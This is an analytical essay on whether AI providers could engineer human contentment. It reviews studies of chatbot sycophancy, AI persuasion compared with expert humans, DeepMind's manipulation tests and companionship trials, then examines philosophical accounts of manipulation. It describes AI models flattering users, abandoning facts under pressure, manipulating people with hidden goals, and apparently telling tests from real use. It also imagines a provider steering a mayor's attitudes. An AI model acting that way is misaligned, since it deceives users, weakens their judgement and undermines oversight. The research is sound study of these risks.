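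Studies from outside the laboratories have been less encouraging. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a study published in *Science* that March, in which eleven models endorsed users' actions 49 percentage points more often than people, who endorsed them 39% of the time. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of about 2,000 online forum posts where most commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In November, BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reported on a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate facts when users disagreed.

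It is less clear whether models as a whole are improving. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plots the sycophancy of many models against their release dates. Every model gave more considerations for the user's view than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. According to Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models found that almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but that the tendency to agree with users had grown.

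These results conflict less than they seem. The laboratories mostly compare a new model with their own earlier ones, while the *Science* study compares models with people. A model can flatter users much less than its predecessor and still agree with them far more often than a friend would. The definitions also differ, since giving up a fact under pressure is different from taking someone's side in a quarrel.

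Scores on such tests may also become less reliable. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal activity appeared to distinguish tests from real use in most cases, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

None of these measurements would necessarily detect a model that lowered people's aspirations. It might often disagree with people, telling them that their plans were unrealistic and that they should be grateful for what they had, and so appear less sycophantic than most models. The closest measure is Anthropic's count of "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. These were slightly more common in Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. The increase shows that a laboratory can reduce flattery and get more discouragement at the same time, though it isn't evidence that the model changed what anyone wanted.

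## How far can AI systems change what people think and want?

A ten-minute conversation with a chatbot can change a person's opinion on a political issue, and recent models do this better than expert human persuaders. Researchers know much less about whether AI can change how satisfied people are with their lives, which matters more for the contentment test.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated it again. On average, the conversations raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41%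 more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

The researchers compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and had chatbots send the most promising of at least twelve drafts. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. A group without a large laboratory's resources could therefore build a very persuasive system.

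Giving the models personal information added less than half a point to their effect on opinions, although many people worry that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Supplying facts worked much better. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive.

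However, the facts were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 466,769 claims with an AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, and it rated 81% of them accurate. But the accuracy of the newer GPT-4o's claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to rely on facts. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. Lying did not seem to help in itself, since a model that the researchers told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem more like a by-product of making so many claims.

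A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change.

### AI against human persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran an online quiz with 1,242 people, some as quiz takers and some as persuaders. All the quiz takers earned money for correct answers. One group answered alone, one was paired with human persuaders, and one was paired with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The persuaders, human or AI, tried to talk quiz takers into a particular answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

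Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and human persuaders' advice 59.9%. The gap was wider when the advice was wrong, at 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70% of the questions right, compared with 55% for those Claude was misleading. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was more persuasive than humans when deceiving quiz takers, but not significantly more persuasive overall.

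Claude's advantage also shrank by about a point with each question, from 13 points at the start. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers followed it much less afterwards, but the same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. People can apparently learn to distrust a machine when they catch it giving a wrong answer. That is easier to do with a trivia question than with advice to expect less from life, because nobody can look up whether the advice is right.

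Other early comparisons gave mixed results. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree more afterwards were 82% higher than in debates between people. Without that information, the odds were 21% higher, which could easily have been chance. Because the 82% estimate is very imprecise, it is weaker evidence about personalisation than the small effect in the much larger UK experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. The results depended heavily on the model, the topic and the design of the conversation.

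Experiments with newer models and much better human persuaders point clearly the other way. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and a control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinions on UK policies relative to the control group, and how much further the AI systems shifted them.

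| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The average shift they produced rose to 9.7 points, though the improvement may have been due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

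The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more. A typical AI reply was 294 words long and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were barely more likely to suspect lies when more of the claims were false.

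Most of the effect wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports instead that a chatbot's effect on people's judgements of moral scenarios had grown two weeks later. But that study had only 53 participants, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

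AI therefore outperforms skilled people at changing strangers' political opinions in writing. The experiments do not show that it would also outperform them in speech or face to face, or that it would outperform a friend or doctor whom the listener trusts.

### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg and Wagner's team also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. The team gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, some to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity, and some to a chatbot about a neutral topic. Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect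 on what they gave.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. AI persuasion raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that what changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. A system that is very good at changing opinions may therefore be no better than others at changing what people do, and success at either is weak evidence about its effect on contentment.

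AI can easily steer shoppers who have no strong preference. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, and randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. People who used an ordinary search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, hardly more than by chance. When an AI agent promoted the sponsored books in conversation, people chose one 61.2% of the time. Labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce this, and when the researchers told the agent to hide its purpose, fewer than one person in ten detected it.

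Everyone in that experiment got a book, and people probably gave up little by choosing one title over another. A provider that wanted people to accept less would have to talk them out of something they cared about. Still, the agent's success suggests that it could determine which of several equally attractive things people took, and perhaps steer them to the one that was cheapest to supply.

### Laboratory and government tests

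*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments in which Google DeepMind tested its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, for manipulation, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as guilt, fear and false urgency. For another, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

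In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers had asked it to use such techniques, and 8.8% did when they had not. Both versions changed more people's views than the cards did, but the manipulative version did not change significantly more than the other. In the other subjects, it had an advantage on some measures. In the health experiment, for example, only the manipulative version reversed people's preferences more often than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures.

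Counting manipulative remarks in a transcript is therefore a poor way to estimate how much a model influences people. The count still matters to anyone who objects to manipulation even when it fails, so DeepMind measures both the remarks and their influence.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has focused on measuring influence directly. It supported the contest between AI and expert persuaders, and its researchers worked on the earlier UK experiments. The institute withholds most of the contest transcripts from outsiders, partly because records of which conversations changed people's minds could help someone train a more persuasive model.

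Legal rules may require stronger evidence of harm than these tests provide. As Akbulut and colleagues explain, the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. Researchers cannot ethically cause such harm, so they use small sums and invented products. Their tests also last only minutes, so they would not detect a system that lowered people's expectations over several years.

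### Flattery and dependence

The *Science* study that found that models endorse users' actions far more often than people do also tested how flattery affects users. In an earlier version, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to flatter them or not to. After eight rounds, those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

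Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment in the published version, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. The live experiment measured people's views straight after the conversation and compared two chatbots, so some of the difference may come from the plainer chatbot making people more self-critical.

Over a few weeks, a flattering chatbot can make people less satisfied with other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, users of a flattering chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between styles of reply, most preferred flattery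 because it made them feel most understood. Such a chatbot could score well in surveys of its users while making the rest of their lives seem worse.

In Anthropic's study of ordinary Claude use, Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations were considerably more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle than in general use, and that they became more frequent over time. Users tended to favour these conversations. In some, Claude supported a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users seem to have sent word for word.

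The study records the potential for harm and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many people Claude actually changed. But the ratings suggest that an AI provider could not rely on people's approval to tell whether it was weakening their judgement.

### Weeks of company

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, distinguished liking a chatbot from wanting more of it. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to make it anything from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Each of 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

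At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but people's desire for the AI did not fade in the same way. Users of the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and after a month they were almost 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Among all participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. The effects were strongest for a moderately warm chatbot, and the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level.

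The warm versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health, and the estimates were precise enough to make a large effect very unlikely, at least over four weeks. Users wanted more of something that did them no measurable good, which is close to the reverse of what a provider would need to make people content with less.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports another four-week trial, in which people talked to ChatGPT every day. The conversations shifted their preferences about AI emotional support even when they had not chosen to receive it.

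Taking AI away can also reveal its effects. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 ChatGPT users in the US, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, and asked half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. Those who stopped for two weeks met more people in person, and their loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation relative to the other group, enough to make an average person less lonely than about 54% of people. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. Two weeks after the trial ended, the two-week group was still less lonely than the other group.

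This result calls for caution because the effect was small, everyone who took part was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and more people dropped out of the one-day group. But it is relevant to the contentment test because neither emotional state nor wider wellbeing changed significantly. If the finding is right, people had lost some human contact to their chatbots without feeling noticeably worse overall, and a survey of their general mood would not have detected the loss.

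Surveys are the only evidence over longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up heavy social use had lower wellbeing, mostly because they spent less time with people in person. Unhappy people may also turn to chatbots more, so the study cannot establish that the chatbots caused the lower wellbeing.

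### Satisfaction with life

AI can improve people's mood for a while. According to *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people were happier just after short conversations with a chatbot about emotional topics than after writing about the same topics alone. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) followed students who used a wellbeing app for six weeks. Compared with a control group, they had more positive feelings and became less lonely, but had no fewer negative feelings.

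*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to changing people instead of their circumstances. People who had recently been through a breakup either had one session with a chatbot that helped them rethink their beliefs about it or only answered questionnaires. The chatbot session produced a lasting fall in distress, with the main comparison after a week. It helped people mind the loss less, and most of them would presumably be glad of that. But a provider could use a similar method to make people mind losses it had caused less.

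Less distress about one event does not amount to lasting satisfaction with life. Researchers have sometimes measured life satisfaction, but seldom for long. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) used a standard life satisfaction questionnaire immediately before and after people wrote about gratitude with AI support. A difference over so short a time would be weak evidence of how they felt the following month. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) asked 1,284 users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, about life satisfaction when they joined and again after four weeks. It counted only people who answered both surveys, so it left out those who skipped the second, perhaps because Ash wasn't helping.

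There is even less research on aspirations. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) gave some participants an AI career coach, which asked about their work and priorities before helping them set three goals for the coming month. As the title indicates, the aim was to help people achieve more. People seem willing to act on such advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which people reported following an AI's advice on careers, health and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

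No published experiment seems to have had an AI system try to lower people's aspirations or make them content with less. The literature is large and growing quickly, so one may exist, but none of the well-known studies attempted this, and researchers would have good ethical reasons not to.

### Four targets and a superhuman persuader

The experiments measured several different things, which respond to AI in different ways:

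| What AI might change | Size of the effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A belief about one issue | 12.9 points out of 100 for AI, 7.3 for human persuaders | 1.9 points for AI after five to ten months |
| A purchase or vote | 61% chose a sponsored book, against 22% with a search engine; real votes not measured | Unknown for purchases; an effect on donations had gone after four and a half months |
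| Satisfaction with a conversation | Warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones | 4 points by the twentieth conversation |
| Lasting satisfaction with life | No detectable change in general wellbeing in two trials of two to four weeks | Unknown |

The evidence on votes is indirect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI changed which candidates people said they preferred, but they leave its effect on actual votes to future work.

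These figures don't show how persuasive a superhuman system could be. If the trend in the 2025 UK experiments continued, a model trained with a thousand times more computing power would shift opinions by about five more points in a single conversation. That would be a large advantage in an election but far short of mind control. A system that persuades by making many claims might soon reach a limit, because people can read only so many in ten minutes. But a far more capable system might discover methods that neither people nor current models use.

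The fading of most effects is not very reassuring either, because participants went back to lives in which nothing kept repeating the chatbot's case. An AI provider that supplied people's news, schooling and company could repeat its case for decades and keep them from hearing a better one. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The quiz experiment suggests that people may grow more resistant, but only if they can find out when the machine is wrong.

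AI may still be able to make people content, even though the trials found no measurable gain in wellbeing. The trials were short, and their designers were studying the effects of companionship or its absence, not trying to make people satisfied by whatever means worked. The long-running surveys of people who became poor or disabled are better evidence that discontent can last, but those people did not have a tireless, trusted companion encouraging them to accept their situation.

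How worrying the evidence is also depends on what contentment means. No experiment has shown that AI can produce lasting satisfaction with life as a whole, which is Huseby's sense of contentment. But Frankfurt's sense requires only that a person stop seeking more, and a change of opinion might be enough for that. The mayor who resents government by machines holds a political view, and AI is good at changing political views. In the contest with expert persuaders, 48% of the people who began by opposing the AI's position supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people. If an AI persuaded the mayor that machines govern better than he did, he might stop seeking a say in how his town is run. He would then be content with his share of power in Frankfurt's sense, even if he was as unhappy as before.

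## What is wrong with contentment that someone else has engineered?

Suppose the AI provider sets out to change the former mayor. It talks to him at breakfast every day for two years, and by the end he has lost his resentment, sleeps well and spends his mornings in the garden. His contentment is engineered because another party deliberately produced it by changing him instead of his circumstances. His grandchildren are also content to let machines run their town, but nobody set out to make them so.

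The mayor's state of mind may now be just like his grandchildren's, except that the provider chose it for him and can act to preserve it. If he starts to wonder about elections, the provider can notice and change what it says to him. Nobody is there to steer his grandchildren back if they read a history book and start to wonder too.

A provider might reply that everyone's attitudes come from influences they didn't choose, so one more makes no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) answers a similar defence with an example. Jones is riding a packed subway train to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes.

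Still, deliberate influence is often harmless. A woman who asks a therapist to cure her fear of flying wants another person to change how she feels, and nobody finds her calm on the plane suspect. The mayor didn't ask to be influenced, but children don't ask for the constant influence of their parents and teachers either. Many philosophers would say that what matters is whether the influence is manipulative.

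### Manipulation with true statements

Suppose the provider never lies to the mayor. It drafts hundreds of true remarks, predicts how each would affect his discontent, and uses the ones that should reduce it most. It tells him that nobody has died on the town's roads since machines took over, and that other retired mayors became happier after taking up gardening. It does not mention that the next town has kept its elected council, which works well.

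Most accounts of manipulation describe it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Taken literally, bypassing reason means influencing people without their thinking about it at all, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. The provider doesn't do this, because the mayor considers each remark before he accepts it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more broadly, as hidden influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The mayor knows that the provider talks to him but not how it chooses what to say, so their definition covers his case.

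The definition would stop covering his case if the provider told him about its method, even though telling him might change the result no more than labels did in the e-book experiment. It also leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice and still call manipulation.

Moti Gorin suggests instead that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The provider would have made different remarks, even ones irrelevant to running a town, if those had worked better. But people can have several kinds of reason for the same attitude. If the mayor would be happier without his resentment, he has a self-interested reason to give it up, and the provider could say it was tracking that reason.

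On the trickery account, a manipulator makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Robert Noggle defended a version in 1996 that includes attention, which falls short when people dwell on things that matter less to their choice. This version fits the mayor well. Everything he believes may be true, but the provider has kept his attention on road deaths and gardens, and he never thinks about the next town.

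Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether something is manipulation. Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators must aim at something they themselves consider faulty. An AI system that has only learned which remarks work may have no view about what is faulty, in which case it has not manipulated anyone by his standard. Other philosophers use an objective standard, by which it matters whether the mayor's picture is actually distorted. If the next town's council were corrupt and useless, leaving it out would have distorted nothing important. Anne Barnhill adds that the faults are typically not in the person's own interest, so the provider could argue in its defense that the mayor now sleeps well.

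The breakfast conversations seem free of pressure. The standard example of pressure, from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, is a patient who takes a drug because refusing would upset the doctor. But the mayor depends on the provider for his house and medicine, so if its manner became slightly colder whenever he complained, he might feel obliged to be cheerful in a way he never would with a neighbour.

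Michael Klenk's account of manipulation probably fits this case best. He holds that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals any reasons to those people. Manipulators need not wish to mislead, so the account would cover a chatbot that had learned from users' ratings to say whatever won approval. Klenk's manipulator resembles the bullshitter in Harry Frankfurt's "On Bullshit", who doesn't care whether what he says is true. The provider does care about truth, but not about whether the truths it selects are good reasons for the mayor to be content.

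Klenk's account may count too much as manipulation. A job applicant who wears an expensive suit probably doesn't care whether it reveals anything about her work, and it seems harsh to call her manipulative. Shlomo Cohen accepts that manipulation has no sharp boundary, and argues that it is not even typically bad, since a little of it helps people get along.

Even if the provider manipulated the mayor, his contentment might still count. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Perhaps he should have found a better way to help. But if Tonya is glad a year later to be living safely on her own, her gladness is as good a sign as anyone's that her life has improved. To discount the mayor's contentment, we need to find something wrong with the contentment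 itself, as well as with how the provider treated him.

### Satisfaction that shows how well a life is going

One explanation comes from the philosopher Wayne Sumner, who argues in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) that welfare is authentic happiness, meaning satisfaction that is both informed and autonomous. He rejects hedonism, the theory that how well a life goes depends only on how pleasant it is to the person living it. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, illustrates the difference with a businessman who dies falsely believing that his family loves him, his neighbours respect him and his firm is thriving. Hedonism implies that his life went very well, which Sumner finds unconvincing.

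Sumner considers people well informed about their lives when no further information would change how they evaluate those lives. This standard is much harder for a provider to meet than a rule against lying. If hearing about the next town's council would make the mayor less satisfied, his present satisfaction does not show how well off he is, even if everything he believes is true. The same applies if learning how the provider had chosen its remarks would make him less satisfied.

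Sumner lets the person decide how to react to new information. If the businessman had learned the truth, he might have concluded that his life had been a farce, or that it had been great anyway. Petersen objects that people may judge the same period differently at different times, and that Sumner does not clearly say which informed judgement is authoritative. The mayor might be furious on the day he learns about the provider's method and untroubled a year later. If the provider has kept talking to him in the meantime, it may have helped cause his second reaction.

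Petersen also describes someone who points a toy gun at you and counts to ten. You believe the gun is real and have never felt worse in your life. As Petersen reads the information requirement, your terror does not count against your welfare, because it rests on a false belief. That is hard to accept. If baseless terror is bad for people, then presumably the mayor's peaceful mornings are good for him, whatever produced them.

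But a critic of engineered contentment can agree that the mayor's mornings are good for him without accepting his contentment as evidence that he has enough. The terror, likewise, was bad for you even though it was no evidence that you were about to die.

Sumner's autonomy requirement is aimed at people whose standards have fallen through indoctrination or exploitation, and who he says "have never had the opportunity to form their own values at all". The mayor did have that opportunity, and the provider later helped to replace the values he formed. Hawkins (2008), in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, argues that the requirement focuses on the social origins of people's values and overlooks attitudes with deeper psychological roots, which can be just as bad for them. A provider might leave the mayor's belief in democracy alone but convince him that he was never much good at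 governing, so that he still values elections but no longer wants to stand in one.

Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's definition of authenticity commits him to an extreme form of subjectivism. Subjectivists about welfare generally give people's own attitudes authority over how well their lives are going, so it is difficult for them to criticise a provider that has changed someone so thoroughly that no new information would disturb that person's contentment.

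### Attitudes with the wrong history

Some properties depend only on how a thing is now, and others depend on its past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, a survey of theories of free will, contrasts weight with sunburn. An object can weigh two kilos whatever its history, but a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. On historical accounts, autonomy is like sunburn, so two people might have the same values even though only one holds them autonomously.

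The philosopher Alfred Mele supports this kind of view with stories of overnight change. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) adapts one in which psychologists erase the values of Beth, an exceptionally sweet person, while she sleeps. They replace them with those of Chuck, who has trained himself to be wholeheartedly cruel. Beth wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, fully approves of this desire on reflection, and kills him. Many people think that she did not act freely, even though she endorses the killing as fully as Chuck would have. Psychologists could install more modest values in the same way. An architect who went to bed full of plans might wake up with a hermit's values and be delighted to own a single bowl.

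Mele and others say that such a change bypasses people's capacities to assess, endorse and sustain their values. This explains the architect's case well, but not the mayor's, because the mayor used those capacities throughout, weighing each remark and often arguing with it. The provider controlled only what he was given to think about, much as a school does. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* notes that many everyday influences may also bypass these capacities. Bypassing alone would therefore not distinguish the provider from an ordinary upbringing.

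John Christman's test works better for gradual change, because it relies on the mayor's own reaction. Roughly, a value is a person's own if they would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how they came to hold it. Someone could show the mayor the provider's discarded drafts and its daily predictions of his mood. If he felt alienated from what he had become, his contentment would not be his own.

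But a skilful provider would prepare him for that day. Christman therefore also requires that nothing distort the person's reflection. This seems right, but it is hard to tell whether a man is reflecting honestly when the provider has spent two years shaping his outlook. Hawkins also points out that people whose values pass Christman's test may still make choices that are bad for them.

Historical accounts also risk discounting everyone's contentment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* sets out an argument that manipulated people are not free, that people whose actions have ordinary causes beyond their control are no different in any relevant way, and that they are therefore not free either. By a similar argument, if the mayor's contentment does not count because causes outside his control produced it, perhaps nobody's does. Anyone who wants to discount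 only engineered contentment has to explain why deliberate causes are worse than accidental ones.

### The experience machine and *Brave New World*

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known argument that more matters to people than how their lives feel. The machine can give people any experience they want. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain could seem to be writing a great novel and believe it was really happening. Nozick expects most of us to refuse to plug in, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

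Some of this reluctance may come from people's attachment to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave for a real life they knew nothing about. Nearly half chose to stay. People whose contentment has been engineered are in a similar position, because they would have to give up the altered life they now have.

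The experience machine also deceives its users about nearly everything, whereas the mayor's house and garden are real. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes something closer to the mayor's situation. Its citizens live in a real city and do real work. The state grows them in bottles to fit their place in society, plays them recorded lessons while they sleep, and supplies a pleasant drug called soma. The lessons teach children of the Beta class to be glad they are not Alphas, because Alphas have to work so hard. Mustapha Mond, one of the rulers, says of the citizens that "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get".

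This society repels most readers, but engineering may not be the main reason. The citizens have no families, serious literature or lasting love, and anyone who values these will object to a life without them, however people came to accept it. We can isolate the effect of engineering by imagining that the same society had developed by accident over several centuries. Readers who found it just as bleak would be objecting to what the citizens lacked, and that objection might also apply to the mayor's grandchildren. Only readers who thought better of the accidental version would be objecting to what Mond had done.

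### Consent from minds that someone designed

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman discuss the danger to machines. They tentatively propose that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without it. But they warn that consent does not reliably protect even an AI as capable as a human adult, particularly "where consent is engineered". A company could design a mind that would agree to anything and then copy it a million times. They also say that people should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created.

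They don't object to design in general. They think it is usually acceptable to give an AI particular motivations, and that an AI able to judge how it was created should be likely to approve. So approval is desirable, but it does not prove that the AI is being treated well.

The same reasoning applies to humans, because it doesn't depend on what a mind is made of. Consent normally protects people because they withdraw it when others treat them badly. If someone has arranged for them to consent however they are treated, it no longer protects them. Bostrom and Shulman expect that humans might be easy for powerful AI systems to persuade, and that advanced technology will allow fairly precise control of human motivation. They warn that people may misjudge a change to their motivation and then, because of the change, not want to reverse it.

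The objection is stronger for humans than for designed minds because humans can have earlier wishes that the engineering overrides. The mayor had spent his life in public service and wanted to continue. Children whom a provider shaped from birth would be more like new digital minds, which have no earlier wishes to override.

The comparison also has a limit. Engineered consent is most troubling when it conceals misery, and the mayor is not miserable.

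### What has a contented person lost?

A defender of the provider could build a good case on that fact. The mayor is happier than he has been for years, and this seems likely to last. When someone shows him the drafts and the predictions, he says he is grateful. Anyone who wants to restore his resentment has to say who would benefit. The mayor would be worse off and would object. His earlier self might have welcomed the change back, but no longer exists to benefit from it.

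His critics also accept changes that nobody chose. If a minor stroke had softened his temper, they would not call for treatment to make him bitter again. And they praise therapists for helping people mind their losses less. If the provider's method is gentler than grief and works better than therapy, refusing to use it could seem cruel.

Cyr also argues that a lack of control over one's character cannot rule out freedom. Everyone starts out with desires and tendencies they did not choose, so if people can ever act freely, their first free actions must come from a character they had no control over. A person like Beth may therefore be free too, though Cyr thinks she is less free than someone who has gradually shaped her own values.

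He draws on a Greg Egan story, "Reasons to Be Cheerful", in which brain damage leaves a man unable to feel pleasure. Doctors give him an implant based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. It makes him enjoy everything, so he uses software to set how much he will like each kind of thing. At first he worries that his choices are not really his. Later he reflects that evolution and his parents had always influenced his mind, and that 4,000 more contributors make little difference.

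However, Egan's character sets the controls himself, unlike the mayor. This matters even if both men are equally happy. Suppose a man who owes his neighbour £10,000 hypnotises her into believing that she doesn't want it back. She may be no worse off, if she had no use for the money, but he still owes it to her. If she had become generous on her own and forgiven the debt, he would owe her nothing. People should not be able to cancel what they owe by altering the person they owe it to, so it matters whether such a change was caused deliberately or by accident.

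This answers much of the defender's case without showing that the mayor is worse off. But the neighbour's debt was fixed before the hypnosis, whereas the contentment test is supposed to set how much the provider owes. For the mayor, we can at least ask what would have made him content before the breakfasts began.

People whose contentment has been engineered may also have lost a form of protection. People born unable to feel pain are spared much suffering, but they often injure themselves badly because they don't feel when to stop. Ordinary discontent helps people notice that their situation is getting worse and moves them to complain. If the provider has ensured that the mayor would stay content even without his garden, he is less likely to resist when someone takes it away. The lasting contentment that the defender cites is therefore partly a reason for concern.

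A defender could reply that this provider is benevolent and will never take the garden. In that case the loss of protection does no harm, but critics can still object that the provider made a decision that belonged to the mayor, and that a life without a say in public affairs lacks something. The mayor no longer cares who made the decision or whether he has a say, so the critics have to argue that these things matter for him anyway.

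### Frankfurt and the origin of attitudes

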